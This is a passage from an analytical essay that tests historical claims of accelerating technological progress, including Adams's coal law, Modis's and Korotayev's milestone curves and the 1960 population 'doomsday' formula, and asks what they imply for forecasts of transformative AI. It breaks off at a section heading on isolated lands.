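# Has technological progress been accelerating? The historical evidence and what it implies for forecasting AI

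## What it would mean for progress to accelerate

Accelerating change is the idea that technological progress has sped up throughout history and will continue to do so. Historians and futurists have argued for it using the dates of inventions, figures on population, output and energy, and the performance of machines. Many forecasts of transformative AI, meaning AI that changes the economy as much as the industrial revolution did, rest partly on this idea. The argument is that if major innovations have come at ever shorter intervals, the next one should be near. Whether history supports this depends a good deal on what "accelerating" means and what one measures.

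### Adams's law and von Neumann's remark

The American historian Henry Adams made an early attempt to measure the acceleration of progress. In *A Law of Acceleration* (1904, Standard Ebooks edition), he used coal as his measure and estimated that the useful power the world got from it doubled every ten years between 1840 and 1900. He counted power rather than tons because engines had improved, and by 1900 they got three to four times as much work out of each ton as they had sixty years earlier. As a check, he started with the 30,000 horsepower of an ocean steamer's engines in 1905 and halved it for each decade back to 1835. This gave 234 horsepower, which he considered accurate enough for his purposes. He had no data for 1400 to 1800, so he assumed a doubling time of 25 or 50 years. He expected every American alive in 2000 to "know how to control unlimited power".

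Adams's figure holds up for the nineteenth century. The Encyclopédie de l'énergie's *World Energy Consumption 1800-2000* puts world coal use at the equivalent of 28 million tonnes of oil in 1840 and 480 million in 1900. That is about four doublings, and Adams's allowance for better engines brings it to about six, or one a decade. Growth was much slower in the twentieth century. Coal use reached 2,116 million tonnes in 2000, a little over two doublings where his law predicts ten. Counting other fuels does not close the gap, since total energy use rose only about eightfold, and machines would have had to become some 120 times as efficient to make up the difference. The International Energy Agency, in *Coal Mid-Year Update 2026*, expects coal production to fall slightly this year.

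Adams tried again in *The Rule of Phase Applied to History* (1909), this time with phases of human thought. He dated a "Mechanical Phase" from 1600 to 1900 and supposed that the length of each phase in years was the square root of the length of the one before, so 300 years of mechanical thought followed 90,000 years of religious thought. An "Electric Phase" of about seventeen and a half years would end in 1917, and an "Ethereal Phase" of about four years would bring thought "to the limit of its possibilities in the year 1921". If the Mechanical Phase lasted a century longer, the end would come in about 2025.

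People now remember the later date. *Making AI Inevitable* (Fisher and Severini, 2025) traces today's arguments about transformative AI back to Adams and credits him with progress resembling "a straight line to infinity" by or before 2025. Adams applied that phrase to the twentieth century as a whole, and his main answer was 1921. A worse problem than the date is that his square-root calculation depends on the unit of time, and nothing in history favours years over months. Three hundred years are 3,600 months, and the square root of 3,600 is 60, so calculating in months makes the Electric Phase last five years instead of seventeen.

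The word "singularity" entered the discussion half a century later. In *John von Neumann 1903-1957*, a memorial article for his fellow mathematician, Ulam (1958) recalled a conversation with von Neumann about the ever faster progress of technology, which seemed to be approaching "some essential singularity in the history of the race", after which human life could not go on as before. Ulam was paraphrasing the conversation, and he gave no date or measure. Von Neumann wrote of an "accelerating industrial revolution" in *Can We Survive Technology*, a 1955 essay for the magazine Fortune (republished 2013). He argued there that industry had run out of new territory to expand into, and said explicitly that he meant this geographical limit and not a limit on technological progress.

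*The Singularity Controversy, Part I* (2016) reads von Neumann's remark as a claim about a discontinuity, or turning point, in human history, and treats acceleration as a separate matter. The distinction is useful because progress could speed up for centuries without a discontinuity, or reach one after a long period of steady growth.

### Gains, growth rates and intervals

The claim that progress is accelerating can mean that each year adds more than the year before, that the growth rate (the percentage by which a quantity rises in a year) is rising, or that major events come at shorter intervals. People shift between these claims, but evidence for one is often not evidence for the others.

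The table shows a quantity that starts at 100. It grows by 10% every year in the left half, while in the right half its growth rate rises by two percentage points a year.

| Year | Size, steady rate | Gain | Growth rate | Size, rising rate | Gain | Growth rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | | | 100 | | |
| 1 | 110 | 10 | 10% | 110 | 10 | 10% |
| 2 | 121 | 11 | 10% | 123.2 | 13.2 | 12% |
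| 3 | 133.1 | 12.1 | 10% | 140.4 | 17.2 | 14% |
| 4 | 146.4 | 13.3 | 10% | 162.9 | 22.5 | 16% |

The yearly gain gets larger in both halves, but the growth rate rises only in the right half. The left half shows exponential growth. Its percentage rate is constant, even though people use "exponential" in everyday speech to describe something running out of control. Its doubling time, the time the quantity takes to double, is therefore constant too.

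Intervals are trickier because their length depends on what one counts as an event. Here is the same steady 10% growth, first with an event at every additional 100 units and then with an event at every doubling.

| Equal amounts | Years taken | Doublings | Years taken |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 to 200 | 7.3 | 100 to 200 | 7.3 |
| 200 to 300 | 4.3 | 200 to 400 | 7.3 |
| 300 to 400 | 3.0 | 400 to 800 | 7.3 |
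| 400 to 500 | 2.3 | 800 to 1,600 | 7.3 |

A list of milestones with shrinking gaps is compatible with a constant growth rate if each milestone represents a similar absolute amount of progress. If each represents a doubling, shrinking gaps mean that the growth rate is rising. Few lists include an explanation of how much progress each milestone represents.

### The curves

The equation for exponential growth is dy/dt = s*y. The left side is the speed at which the quantity y increases, and s is the growth rate. Roodman (2020), in *On the probability distribution of long-term changes in the growth rate*, uses a more general form that goes back to a 1960 paper on world population:

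dy/dt = s*y^(1+B)

Dividing both sides by y turns the left side into the growth rate, which comes out as s*y^B. If B is 0, size makes no difference and growth is exponential. If B is negative, growth slows in percentage terms as the quantity gets bigger. If B is above 0, the growth rate rises with size. This last case is hyperbolic growth, and its solution goes to infinity at a finite date:

t = y0^(-B) / (s*B)

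Here y0 is the starting size and t is the time from the start. If g is the growth rate at the start, the time left is 1/(B*g), which is finite for any B above zero. A quantity growing at 3% a year has 33 years to go if B is 1, 67 years if B is 0.5 and 333 years if B is 0.1.

Mathematicians call such a date a finite-time singularity, which is a property of the formula. In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, Ord (2026) is not sure that anyone who works with these models believes the real quantity will become infinite. They typically expect the model to stop matching reality before then. He argues that this is not a reason to reject the model. A hyperbola that fits for only a short time may still fit over an enormous range of sizes, and it is useful if it predicts those sizes better than an exponential does.

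Superexponential growth is any growth whose percentage rate keeps rising, and hyperbolic growth is one kind of it. The two terms are easy to confuse because every superexponential case of the equation above is hyperbolic, but Ord shows that other equations behave differently. A curve has a singularity if the time taken by each small gain, added up all the way to infinite size, comes to a finite total. For dy/dt = y*log(y), in which the growth rate rises with the logarithm of size instead of with a power of it, the total is infinite. The quantity eventually overtakes every exponential but is finite at every date. Shrinking doubling times are therefore not enough to establish that a singularity lies ahead.

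Usage also varies. *Jolting Technologies* (2025), a paper on AI capabilities, reserves "superexponential" for growth with a positive third derivative, meaning that the acceleration itself increases over time. An ordinary exponential meets this definition, and so does t^3, even though its percentage growth rate falls over time.

Hyperbolic curves are also easy to misread. On a chart with linear axes, they look flat for a long time and then shoot up, so viewers look for an event that caused the bend. *Explaining the Origin of the Anthropocene and Predicting Its Future* (2017) points out that there is no such event to find, because the growth rate along a hyperbola rises gradually over the whole range, and no moment divides a slow era from a fast one. We need data to tell whether real history followed such a curve or moved in a few distinct jumps.

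An S-curve, or logistic growth, starts out nearly exponential and levels off at a ceiling. Its equation is dy/dt = k*y*(1 - y/K), where K is the ceiling. At 1% of the ceiling, the growth rate is still 99% of its initial value, k, so early measurements give almost no sign of the slowdown. At half the ceiling, the growth rate is half of k. Annual gains keep increasing until that halfway point, even though the growth rate falls from the start. Adams allowed for such a limit when he wrote that if the mind "behaved like a vegetable, it must reach its limits of growth". Hyperbolic growth can also be limited by a ceiling. Ray Kurzweil, the inventor whose charts did much to popularise the idea of accelerating change, accepts that single technologies level off but argues, as Fisher and Severini recount, that a steeper S-curve follows each one.

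### Intervals that halve

Suppose that a major innovation comes after 1,000 years, the next after another 500, the next after 250, and so on, each wait half as long as the one before. The waits add up as follows:

1,000 + 500 + 250 + 125 + ... = 2,000

However many innovations there are, they all fall within 2,000 years. The tenth arrives after 1,998 years, and infinitely many more have to fit into the remaining two. Any other constant fraction below one also gives a finite total. If each wait is 71% of the last, for example, the total is about 3,400 years. Claiming that the intervals shrink by a steady proportion therefore implies an end date, even if none is stated.

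This is hyperbolic growth in another form. When B is 1, each doubling takes half as long as the one before, and when B is 0.5, it takes 71% as long.

The example also shows why the pattern must fail. After ten halvings the wait is less than a year, after twenty it is about eight hours, and after thirty it is 29 seconds. No laboratory, factory or market works that fast. Ord's central point about feedback loops in which each improvement helps produce the next is that they lead to a singularity only if the time for one trip round the loop shrinks rapidly towards zero. If each trip takes some fixed minimum time, there is no singularity, however large the improvements become.

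Waits can also shrink for ever without leading to an end date. If they are 1,000 years divided by 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 and so on, which gives 1,000, 500, 333, 250, 200, their sum has no limit. It passes 2,000 years at the fourth event and 10,000 years at the 12,367th. The equal-amounts column above shrinks in much this way, which is why steady exponential growth never reaches infinity. The series with an end date begins 1,000, 500, 250 and the series without one begins 1,000, 500, 333, so they first differ at the third event, by 83 years.

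### What to measure

Historical dates are rarely that good. Adams admitted that the date of the Renaissance varies by 200 years or more, depending on whether one picks printing, the discovery of America, the telescope or Newton's mechanics as the chief factor. His forecast moved by about a century when he ended one phase a century later. Patented inventions are not much easier to date. Electric cars existed a century ago but have only recently won a modest share of the market, so anyone listing milestones has to choose between the date of the invention and the date of its effect.

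It is also unclear what counts as one innovation. Newcomen built a working steam engine in 1712, and Watt patented a far better one in 1769. A list that includes both has a 57-year interval that is missing from a list with a single entry for the steam engine. ITIF's *Technology Feels Like It's Accelerating*, a sceptical essay from a Washington think tank, describes the smartphone as one more advance in computing platforms that had evolved steadily for 40 or 50 years, but other people would list it as a separate innovation.

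Deciding which innovations are major is harder still, because recent ones come to mind more easily. An earlier piece, ITIF's *Is Technological Change Speeding Up?*, suggests that few people remember the excitement over the audio cassette, the computer mouse and the BASIC programming language in the 1960s. A list that favours recent innovations will show shrinking intervals between them even if progress did not accelerate. The sceptical essay adds that Adams in 1900, the futurist Alvin Toffler in 1970 and the economists Erik Brynjolfsson and Andrew McAfee in 2014 all thought the pace of change in their own time was unprecedented. This is a fair warning about impressions but a weaker argument against acceleration than it seems, because under steady exponential growth all of them would have been right that the annual gains were larger than ever before.

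Measuring population and output avoids having to choose which events to count, but the data are weak. Researchers have estimated world output back to a million years BCE, though Roodman concedes that estimates of how many people lived, and how well, quickly become less certain further back in time. Productivity, usually measured as output per hour of work, is more closely tied to technology and has better records for recent times. But it depends on prices, combines industries that may be moving in opposite directions, and captures quality poorly. ITIF asks, for example, how anyone would quantify the comfort of a modern car compared with a Model T. Productivity figures also don't show why output rose.

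Patents are easy to count, but they vary widely in value, and companies sometimes file them mainly to defend against rivals. Whether patent counts show acceleration also depends on what "acceleration" means. ITIF cites growth in US patents of 3.8% a year from 2006 to 2015 as evidence against acceleration. At that rate the annual number doubles in under twenty years, so each year's increase is larger than the last. To tell whether the growth rate is rising, one would need the rate for earlier decades.

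The performance of a single technology, such as the speed of a computer chip, is the easiest measure to make exact, but it supports only narrow conclusions. A computer that is twice as fast is seldom twice as valuable, and faster chips do little for many other industries. Energy use, the measure Adams chose, counts waste as progress. By that measure, a driver who burns more fuel than a train passenger is more advanced, even if the driver arrives later. The speed of adoption depends partly on income. Americans took up the telephone more slowly than the mobile phone, but part of the difference arose because most of them were poor when the telephone came on sale.

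## Lists of milestones from the origin of life to the internet

Adams worked with a handful of phases and guessed most of their dates. Around 2000, several people took a more systematic approach, collecting dated events from reference works and measuring the gaps between the most important ones. Their lists begin with the first stars or the first living cells, and the gaps shrink from billions of years to a few decades. The charts of such lists in *The Singularity Is Near* (Kurzweil, 2005) are probably the best-known pictures of accelerating change.

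### How the lists were made

Theodore Modis, a physicist who became a forecaster, compiled the list that others have used most. *Forecasting the Growth of Complexity and Change* (Modis, 2002) draws on 302 events from thirteen data sets, including Carl Sagan's Cosmic Calendar, the Encyclopaedia Britannica and a list from the biochemist and Nobel laureate Paul Boyer. Modis plotted the events in a histogram, treated each cluster as one "canonical milestone" and dated it by averaging the dates of its events. This left 28 milestones, from the Big Bang to the internet and the sequencing of the human genome, which he dated to 1995. Kurzweil dropped the Big Bang, so the version most people have seen has 27.

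Modis (2012), in *Why the Singularity Cannot Happen*, acknowledges weaknesses in the data. By then he counted fifteen timelines, only twelve of them independent. One came without dates, so he added them himself. Another consisted of his own guesses, and one source was an assignment a biology professor had posted online for a class.

Modis's clustering of events also affects the spacing of the milestones, because he used time buckets that get wider the further back they lie. A single milestone 430 million years ago covers the Cambrian explosion, the first trees and the first reptiles, which span some 200 million years. At the recent end of the list, modern physics and nuclear energy are separate milestones only 50 years apart.

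Alexander Panov, a physicist in Moscow, presented a similar list of 20 "phase transitions" in 2003, without knowing of Modis's. Panov's list runs from the origin of life 4 billion years ago to the collapse of the Communist bloc in 1991. Korotayev (2018), in *The 21st Century Singularity and its Big History Implications*, compared the two men's sources and found no overlap. Panov cited 30 works, 27 of them in Russian or Russian translation, while Modis used only English ones.

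Kurzweil reprinted Modis's milestones alongside a chart of his own, but Korotayev could not trace the chart's sources. Kurzweil explained the pattern by a "law of accelerating returns", which, as Fisher and Severini recount, he extends back to the beginning of the universe and forward to a singularity in the mid-2040s. He says the rate of major innovations, or "paradigm shifts", doubles about every ten years. He concluded that the 21st century would bring as much progress as 20,000 years at the rate of the year 2000. That figure comes from applying the rate at the end of each decade to the whole decade. If the rate rises smoothly, the total is closer to 15,000 years.

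### From waiting times to a rate

Kurzweil's charts show the time from each event to the next. Korotayev, a researcher at HSE University in Moscow, followed Panov in turning this into a rate, by dividing one year by the wait. Modis dates modern physics to 100 years before 2000 and nuclear energy, the transistor and the structure of DNA to 50 years before. The wait is 50 years, so the rate is 0.02 milestones a year. The 27 milestones give 26 such rates. Korotayev then looked for the end date that would let a simple curve pass closest to all of them, and got this:

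rate = 2.054 / (2029 - t)

Here t is the calendar year. The fit has an R-squared of 0.999, where 1 would be perfect.

The reciprocal of the formula gives the wait in years until the next milestone, (2029 - t)/2.054. The wait was about 100 years in 1829 and 14 years in 2000, and it is a year and a half in 2026. Each wait between successive milestones is about half as long as the one before, as in the series of halving intervals in the previous section. Starting from the internet in 1995, the formula puts further milestones in about 2012, 2020, 2024 and 2026.

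Korotayev shows that this pattern is hyperbolic, not exponential as Kurzweil calls it. In the fitted curve, the rate took 1.8 billion years to rise tenfold between 2 billion and 200 million years ago, but only 18,000 years to do so between 20,000 and 2,000 years ago. Exponential growth would have taken the same time in both cases.

Kurzweil's law, in which the rate of progress doubles every ten years, is exponential, so it doesn't describe his chart, which follows a hyperbola. The two curves are hard to tell apart for a while. Progress in 2026 would be 6 times as fast as in 2000 under the law and 10 times as fast under the hyperbola. By 2028 it would be 7 times as fast under the law and 29 times as fast under the hyperbola.

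An R-squared of 0.999 is less impressive than it sounds, because the rates in the list range from one milestone in 6 billion years to one in 45 years. Almost any rising line drawn through such a range would have a high R-squared. Even if the waits between milestones were typically twice or half as long as the formula gives, R-squared would still be about 0.98.

### Would any list look like this?

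It is possible to produce nearly the same curve without any history. Take 27 events between 10 billion years ago and 5 years ago, the span of Modis's list, and space them evenly in orders of magnitude, so that each is closer to the present than the last by the same factor. The factor works out at 2.28. After an event x years ago, the next comes x/2.28 years ago, and the wait between them is

x - x/2.28 = 0.56x

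The rate is one divided by this, or about 1.8/x. Korotayev's formula is 2.054/x, with x counted back from 2029 instead of 2000. The table compares both with the actual waits in Modis's list.

| Milestone | Years before 2000 | Wait in Modis's list | Korotayev's formula | Even spacing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Origin of life | 4 billion | 2 billion | 1.9 billion | 2.2 billion |
| First stone tools | 2.2 million | 1.6 million | 1.1 million | 1.2 million |
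| Agriculture | 11,000 | 6,100 | 5,400 | 6,200 |
| Greek democracy, Buddha | 2,437 | 1,000 | 1,200 | 1,400 |
| Renaissance | 539 | 314 | 277 | 302 |
| Industrial revolution | 225 | 125 | 124 | 126 |
| Modern physics | 100 | 50 | 63 | 56 |
| Nuclear energy, DNA, transistor | 50 | 45 | 38 | 28 |

Even spacing does about as well as the fitted formula until the last row. The calculation also doesn't depend on the year 2000. Someone who spaced events this way in 1500 would have found a rate of 1.8/x, with x counted back from 1500, and would have thought the rate was about to rise without limit.

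Critics noticed the problem soon after Kurzweil's book came out. In *The Singularity* (Washington Monthly, 2005), the blogger Kevin Drum pointed out that one of the charts stopped about 30 years earlier. He extended the line to the month before he wrote and found that major inventions should by then have been arriving about a week apart. The technology writer Kevin Kelly added in *The Singularity Is Always Near*, an essay on The Technium, that anyone who drew the chart in 1800 would have expected the singularity that year.

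Kurzweil (2006), in *Response to ‘The Singularity Is Always Near’*, called Drum's extension "utterly invalid". The chart's logarithmic time axis counts back from the present, so it cannot show the future. He wrote that the chart's only purpose was to show that acceleration had occurred. For forecasts he preferred charts with an ordinary time axis, such as one of how quickly people adopt new means of communication. This is a fair answer to Drum, but it means that the milestone chart cannot predict when the next milestone will occur. It also leaves open whether the apparent acceleration reflects history or the choice of events.

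Kelly's version of the objection goes too far, though. Removing the later milestones from Modis's list doesn't make the end date earlier, as it should if such lists always gave an end date near their last entry. Fitting Korotayev's formula only to the milestones up to the industrial revolution gives an end date of roughly 2080, with a margin of error of more than a century. Including modern physics brings the date to about 2030, and including nuclear energy brings it to about 2000.

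That is weak evidence for a real hyperbola, because Modis chose the early milestones, too, while looking back from 2000. A list thinned out evenly from that vantage point will still point to 2000 wherever one cuts it off. A better test would be a list drawn up long ago. The closest example is the set of phases Adams published in 1909, whose main end date was 1921, twelve years later.

The computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber suggested why people might space events evenly without meaning to. Schmidhuber, in *New Millennium AI and the Convergence of History*, begins with a series of his own from the history of computing:

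- the first mechanical calculator in 1623
- Babbage's design for a programmable computer about two centuries later
- the theory of computation and the first working computers after another century, between 1931 and 1941
- the World Wide Web after another half century, in 1990

This pattern implied that the next radical change would come by 2015 and that the series would converge between 2030 and 2040. Schmidhuber then asks whether the apparent pattern is a by-product of how people remember. *2006: Celebrating 75 years of AI* (2007) suggests that individuals and history books may both give equal space to successive periods that grow exponentially longer going back in time. A century of recent history would then get as many pages as the previous few centuries, and those as many as the previous few thousand years. This would produce the even spacing in the table and explain why every age has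 had prophets who thought the end was near.

### Do independent lists agree?

Korotayev had serious doubts about the milestones when he first saw them, and he still has many complaints about their selection and dating. What persuaded him to take them seriously was the agreement between Modis and Panov. Only the origin of life has more or less the same name and date in both lists. Between 400 million and 150,000 years ago, Modis has ten milestones and Panov has seven, and few of them match. Yet Panov's list gives almost the same curve:

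rate = 1.886 / (2027 - t)^1.01

The R-squared is again 0.999, and the end dates are two years apart.

This similarity is less of a coincidence than it seems. Events spaced evenly in orders of magnitude produce an exponent close to 1. The constant of about 2 mostly reflects the number of events in the list, and 53 evenly spaced events over Modis's span would give about 3. Both end dates fall about 25 years after the lists were compiled. The compilers used different books, but all of those books were written in the twentieth century, when the Stone Age was distant and the computer was recent, so they share a bias that using separate sources does not remove.

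The end date also depends on the method. Panov used a different technique on his own list and got 2004. Sergey Grinchenko, who analysed another series in 2001, got 1981. Korotayev points out that a 1960 formula for world population has nearly the same end date as his two curves, but he warns against taking such close matches too seriously. The trend also depends on where the list starts. Korotayev's *Complexity growth patterns in the Big History* (2024) describes a few billion years of cosmic development in which the pace slowed, so a list covering only that period would show deceleration.

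The dates have changed a good deal. In the list Kurzweil used, *Homo sapiens* appeared 555,000 years ago and people tamed fire 325,000 years ago. The latest list, in *The Rise and Possible Decline of Societal Complexity* (Modis, 2026), puts fire first, 700,000 years ago, and *Homo sapiens* 300,000 years ago. Modis's conclusions hardly changed, which he takes as a sign that the result is robust. But the curve fits equally well after two major events swap places, so the fit is not a demanding test of the history.

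Modis (2025) answers the objection about memory in *Complexity in the Wake of Artificial Intelligence*, arguing that the most important milestones would survive the passage of time. His fits also depend mainly on the six milestones since the Renaissance, and people are unlikely to have forgotten such a major event in so short a period. This addresses forgetting but not the opposite mistake of overrating recent events. Modis mentions an acquaintance who told him to add Facebook because it was as important as the internet. In 2012 he even wrote that fading memory "by itself would suffice to explain the exponential pattern", a passage he says he got into print despite his editor's vehement objections.

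I think that last concession gives away too much.

If the lists showed acceleration only because we have forgotten older events, people who made much the same stone tools for hundreds of thousands of years would have to have gone through changes as large as the industrial revolution. Archaeologists have found no sign of any. The lists are decent evidence that human life has changed far faster in recent millennia than in the Old Stone Age, but they are poor evidence that the change followed a hyperbola, and they cannot be used to predict the date of a singularity.

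### Modis's S-curve

Modis draws the opposite conclusion from Kurzweil. He defines a milestone's importance as the change it brings multiplied by the time until the next one. If all milestones are equally important, the change each one brings is proportional to one divided by the time until the next, which is Korotayev's rate. Modis then plots the change against each milestone's position in the sequence instead of its date, and fits a bell-shaped curve, the slope of an S-curve.

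He compares this with a fit that he calls exponential, in which the change grows by the same factor with each milestone. The waits then shrink by a constant factor, so in calendar time this is hyperbolic growth again. The two fits give very different dates for the milestones after the internet:

| Milestone | S-curve | "Exponential" |
|---|---|---|
| 29th | 2033 | 2009 |
| 30th | 2078 | 2015 |
| 31st | 2146 | 2018 |
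| 32nd | 2270 | 2020 |
| 33rd | 2515 | 2021 |

In 2012 Modis remarked that the exponential pattern implied more milestones in 2025 than in the entire 20th century. His own fit is more extreme. It predicted a milestone every six days by 2022 and infinite change less than a year later, which plainly did not happen. His remark does not apply to Korotayev's curve, which has a later end date and predicts only about half a milestone in 2025.

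Much of the disagreement is about how to interpret the 45 years between nuclear energy and the internet, a longer gap than the earlier pattern would suggest. On Modis's S-curve, the gap is part of the approach to a peak. Korotayev's fit accommodates it by moving the end date from about 2000 to 2029. One interval is very little evidence, and Modis concedes that the S-curve's slightly better fit is a weak argument. He relies more on the alternative being implausible.

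Modis (2024), in *Links between Entropy, Complexity, and the Technological Singularity*, a paper first published in 2022, reported that none of the five milestones due by 2021 had appeared. At first this seemed to support his view, but he now counts the emergence of AI in 2023 as a milestone comparable to the internet, and it came ten years earlier than his S-curve predicted.

He has since refitted the curve to 14 milestones from human history alone, using 128 events, including 25 that came from ChatGPT and that he checked himself. The new fit puts the peak at about the present and the next milestones around 2050 to 2052, 2085 to 2092 and 2142 to 2163. He suggests the first of these might combine bioengineering, neuroscience, nanotechnology and quantum computing.

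The slowdown is only a forecast so far. In his 2026 list, the waits between milestones since the Renaissance are 287, 103, 46, 46 and 28 years, and no wait in the whole list is longer than the one before it. The slowdown begins only if the next milestone takes more than about 28 years to arrive, so a comparable breakthrough in the 2030s would be strong evidence against the S-curve. Even if none comes, the S-curve will not have passed a real test until the 2050s.

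Modis's record with other S-curves is mixed. He fitted one to US data on deaths from AIDS up to 1988 and predicted a ceiling of 2.3% of all deaths, which matched the figures for the following decade. His internet forecasts were much worse. In 2012 he repeated an earlier finding that the "Internet rush" was over, with ceilings of 72% of the population in the United States, about 67% in the European Union and 33% in the rest of the world within ten years. Internet use has since gone well past all three, to around nine in ten Americans and Europeans and well over half of people elsewhere. An S-curve fitted before growth has clearly slowed can put the ceiling almost anywhere, and Modis's milestones have not clearly slowed.

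The hyperbola can be tested much sooner. Korotayev's formula predicts four milestones between the internet and December 2026, when the wait for the next one should be about a year. Modis counts one since the internet. A more generous compiler could get to four with the smartphone, deep learning, chatbots and this year's mathematical proofs by AI, and neither Modis's list nor Panov's has a rule that would exclude them. Korotayev never expected the curve to continue to its end date of 2029, which he reads as a sign of an inflection point after which development slows down. He thinks the slowdown began decades ago, in 1973 for world population and output.

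## World population and the equation that pointed to November 2026

In *Doomsday*, von Foerster, Mora and Amiot (1960) fitted a curve to about two thousand years of world population estimates and found that it went to infinity on Friday 13 November 2026. That day has passed, and a little over 8 billion people are alive. But the curve had matched the data for a long time, and economists later proposed an explanation for the match.

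### The 1960 formula

All three worked in the electrical engineering department of the University of Illinois. They began with the usual models of animal populations, which grow exponentially when food is unlimited and follow an S-curve when they have to compete for it, like fruit flies in milk bottles. Von Foerster and his colleagues argued that people are different because they communicate. They can form ever larger coalitions until humanity as a whole plays a "two-person game with nature as its opponent". A larger population may be a stronger player, in which case its growth rate rises with its size:

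growth rate = a*N^(1/k)

N is the number of people, and a and k are constants. This is the general growth equation from the first section, with B equal to 1/k. The three gathered 24 population estimates from the time of Christ to 1958, left out any that seemed merely to repeat another, and looked for the curve that came closest:

N = 179 billion / (2026.87 - t)^0.99

Here t is the calendar year. B is 1.01, very close to 1, the value at which each doubling takes half as long as the one before. The population estimates typically differed from the curve by about 7%. The end date had a margin of error of five and a half years either way, so the choice of day was a joke. *The End of Hyperbolic Growth in Human Population and CO2 Emissions* (Yakovenko, 2025) explains that it was von Foerster's birthday.

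The paper claims that Charlemagne could have predicted the formula's end date to within 300 years, Elizabeth I to within 110 and Napoleon to within 30, using the evidence available in their own times. If so, the formula passes a test that milestone lists cannot, because its end date does not simply depend on when the forecaster lived.

Von Foerster was arguing for birth control and did not expect the population to become infinite, according to TIME's contemporary report, *Doomsday in 2026 A.D.* According to the paper, technology had always kept up with population growth, so people would be "squeezed to death" rather than starve. Even this crowding would come late, since the formula gives one person per square metre of land only about eleven hours before the population becomes infinite.

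### When the data left the curve

The equation estimates world population by raising the number of years left until November 2026 to the power 0.99, then dividing 179 billion by the result. In 1960, 66.87 years remained, so the equation gives 179 billion divided by 64.1, or 2.8 billion people. The actual population was 3.0 billion. At the start of 2025, 1.87 years remained, and the equation gives 96 billion.

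The table compares the formula with later estimates. The estimates up to 1990 come from *Population Growth and Technological Change* (Kremer, 1993), the 1999 figure from *Finite-time singularity in the dynamics of the world population* (Johansen and Sornette, 2001), and the 2023 figure from Yakovenko.

| Year | Formula (billions) | Estimate (billions) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.10 | 0.17 |
| 1000 | 0.19 | 0.27 |
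| 1500 | 0.36 | 0.43 |
| 1800 | 0.83 | 0.90 |
| 1900 | 1.48 | 1.63 |
| 1960 | 2.8 | 3.0 |
| 1970 | 3.3 | 3.7 |
| 1980 | 4.0 | 4.5 |
| 1990 | 5.0 | 5.3 |
| October 1999 | 6.8 | 6.0 |
| Mid-2023 | 54 | 8.1 |

After 1960, world population stayed above the formula's prediction until about 1994. Two titles that Umpleby lists in *Papers on World Population* were therefore fair: "Is Doomsday on Target?", a 1975 reply in Science, and his own "World Population: Still Ahead of Schedule", from 1987.

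The growth rate stopped rising around 1970, but someone looking only at total population could have believed the formula for another two decades. The formula implied average growth of 1.6% a year in the 1960s, 1.9% in the 1970s and 2.4% in the 1980s. The actual rates were 2.0%, 1.9% and 1.8%.

### Why people can stand for technology

Thomas Malthus's theory gives a reason to use population as a measure of technology. He argued that population grows until it presses on the food supply. When a better plough or a new crop raises output, people are better off for a while, but more of their children survive and the larger population uses up the gain. Ashraf and Galor (2011), in *Dynamics and Stagnation in the Malthusian Epoch*, sum up the result as a larger but not significantly richer population. Jones (1999), in *Was an Industrial Revolution Inevitable?*, describes thousands of years in which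 technology improved and population grew a great deal while the average standard of living hardly changed.

If that is right, a population's size before the industrial revolution is a rough gauge of how much food its technology could produce. Population is a poor gauge for a rich country today, where better technology mostly raises incomes.

### Kremer's model

Von Foerster and his colleagues gave no economic mechanism for their coalitions. The economist Michael Kremer supplied one by combining Malthus with a simple theory of invention. His model starts with output, which depends on the level of technology, A, and the number of people, p, working a fixed amount of land:

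output = A*p^a

The exponent a is below 1 because each additional worker on the same land adds less output than the one before. Kremer takes it to be about two thirds. Dividing output by the population p gives income per person, A/p^(1-a), which falls as the land gets more crowded.

In the Malthusian part of the model, population rises when income is above a certain level and falls when it is below, so it settles where income equals that level. When a is two thirds, population is then proportional to the cube of A. Technology that is twice as good supports eight times as many people, and population's percentage growth rate is three times that of technology.

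The last ingredient is invention. Kremer assumes that each person has the same chance of coming up with a new idea, however many other people there are. An idea costs the same to invent whether a village or a continent uses it, so a world with twice as many people gets twice as many ideas at no extra cost per head. Each idea raises technology by a given percentage:

growth rate of A = g*p

Here g is the research productivity of one person. Since population grows 1/(1-a) times as fast as technology, it follows that

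growth rate of p = g/(1-a) * p

The growth rate of population is proportional to population. This is hyperbolic growth with B equal to 1, almost exactly what von Foerster and his colleagues had found. It results from the population-ideas feedback, in which more people produce more ideas, ideas raise output, and output supports more people.

The model applies to the world as a whole, or to any region without outside contact, so it does not imply that populous countries should be rich. Kremer's example is Belgium, which had fewer people than Zaire but could use technology invented anywhere.

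Inventions may also get harder to find. Kremer considers a version, based on earlier work by Jones, in which each idea adds a fixed amount to technology instead of a fixed percentage. Population growth is then proportional to p^(2/3), so B falls from 1 to two thirds and the curve still reaches infinity. He rejects the idea that technology speeds up by itself, regardless of how many people there are. Technology doubled in the decades after the Second World War, and a process of that kind that matched the population record would have made technical progress eight times as fast after the doubling, but progress did not speed up by anything close to that.

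### Does the record fit?

Kremer divided the time from 1 million BC to 1990 into 37 periods and compared population at the start of each with the growth rate that followed. Each additional billion people was associated with 0.52 percentage points more annual growth. The fitted line passed almost exactly through the origin, as the model requires, and had an R-squared of 0.92. Three other sets of population estimates gave slopes between 0.50 and 0.82.

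Kremer's slope implies nearly the same date as the 1960 formula. At 0.52% per billion, the 5.33 billion people of 1990 should have been growing at 2.8% a year, and with B equal to 1, population would become infinite 36 years later, in 2026. The match is not independent confirmation, because the regression depends heavily on the last few periods, when growth was fastest. When Kremer gave more weight to the longer periods, the slope barely changed but R-squared fell to 0.62.

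The slope fits the distant past much less well. Starting from the 170 million people alive in AD 1, it gives an infinite population by about 1120. Applied to the actual population, it implies growth of 0.09% a year in AD 1 and 0.29% by 1600, but growth over that period averaged only 0.07%. Kremer points to the Black Death, the Mongol conquests and other disasters, and he is right that growth was still faster than before. It averaged 0.04% a year between 10,000 BC and AD 1, and less than 0.001% in the 190,000 years before that. The growth rate did rise long before factories existed, but it is much less certain that it rose in proportion to population.

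In *Population and Technology*, an early draft, the economist Birchenall (2007) used Kremer's figures to test how the fitted trend changes with the last year included. The data up to 200 BC are compatible with a hyperbola, but one that would have reached today's population by the year 1000. The data up to 1500 show no hyperbolic growth, so they could not have produced the 2026 date, and extending their trend gives fewer than a billion people in 2000. Birchenall adds that the earliest estimates in one common source rest on the assumption that people kept spreading over more land and living more densely on it, which builds acceleration into the data.

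### Lands cut off by the sea

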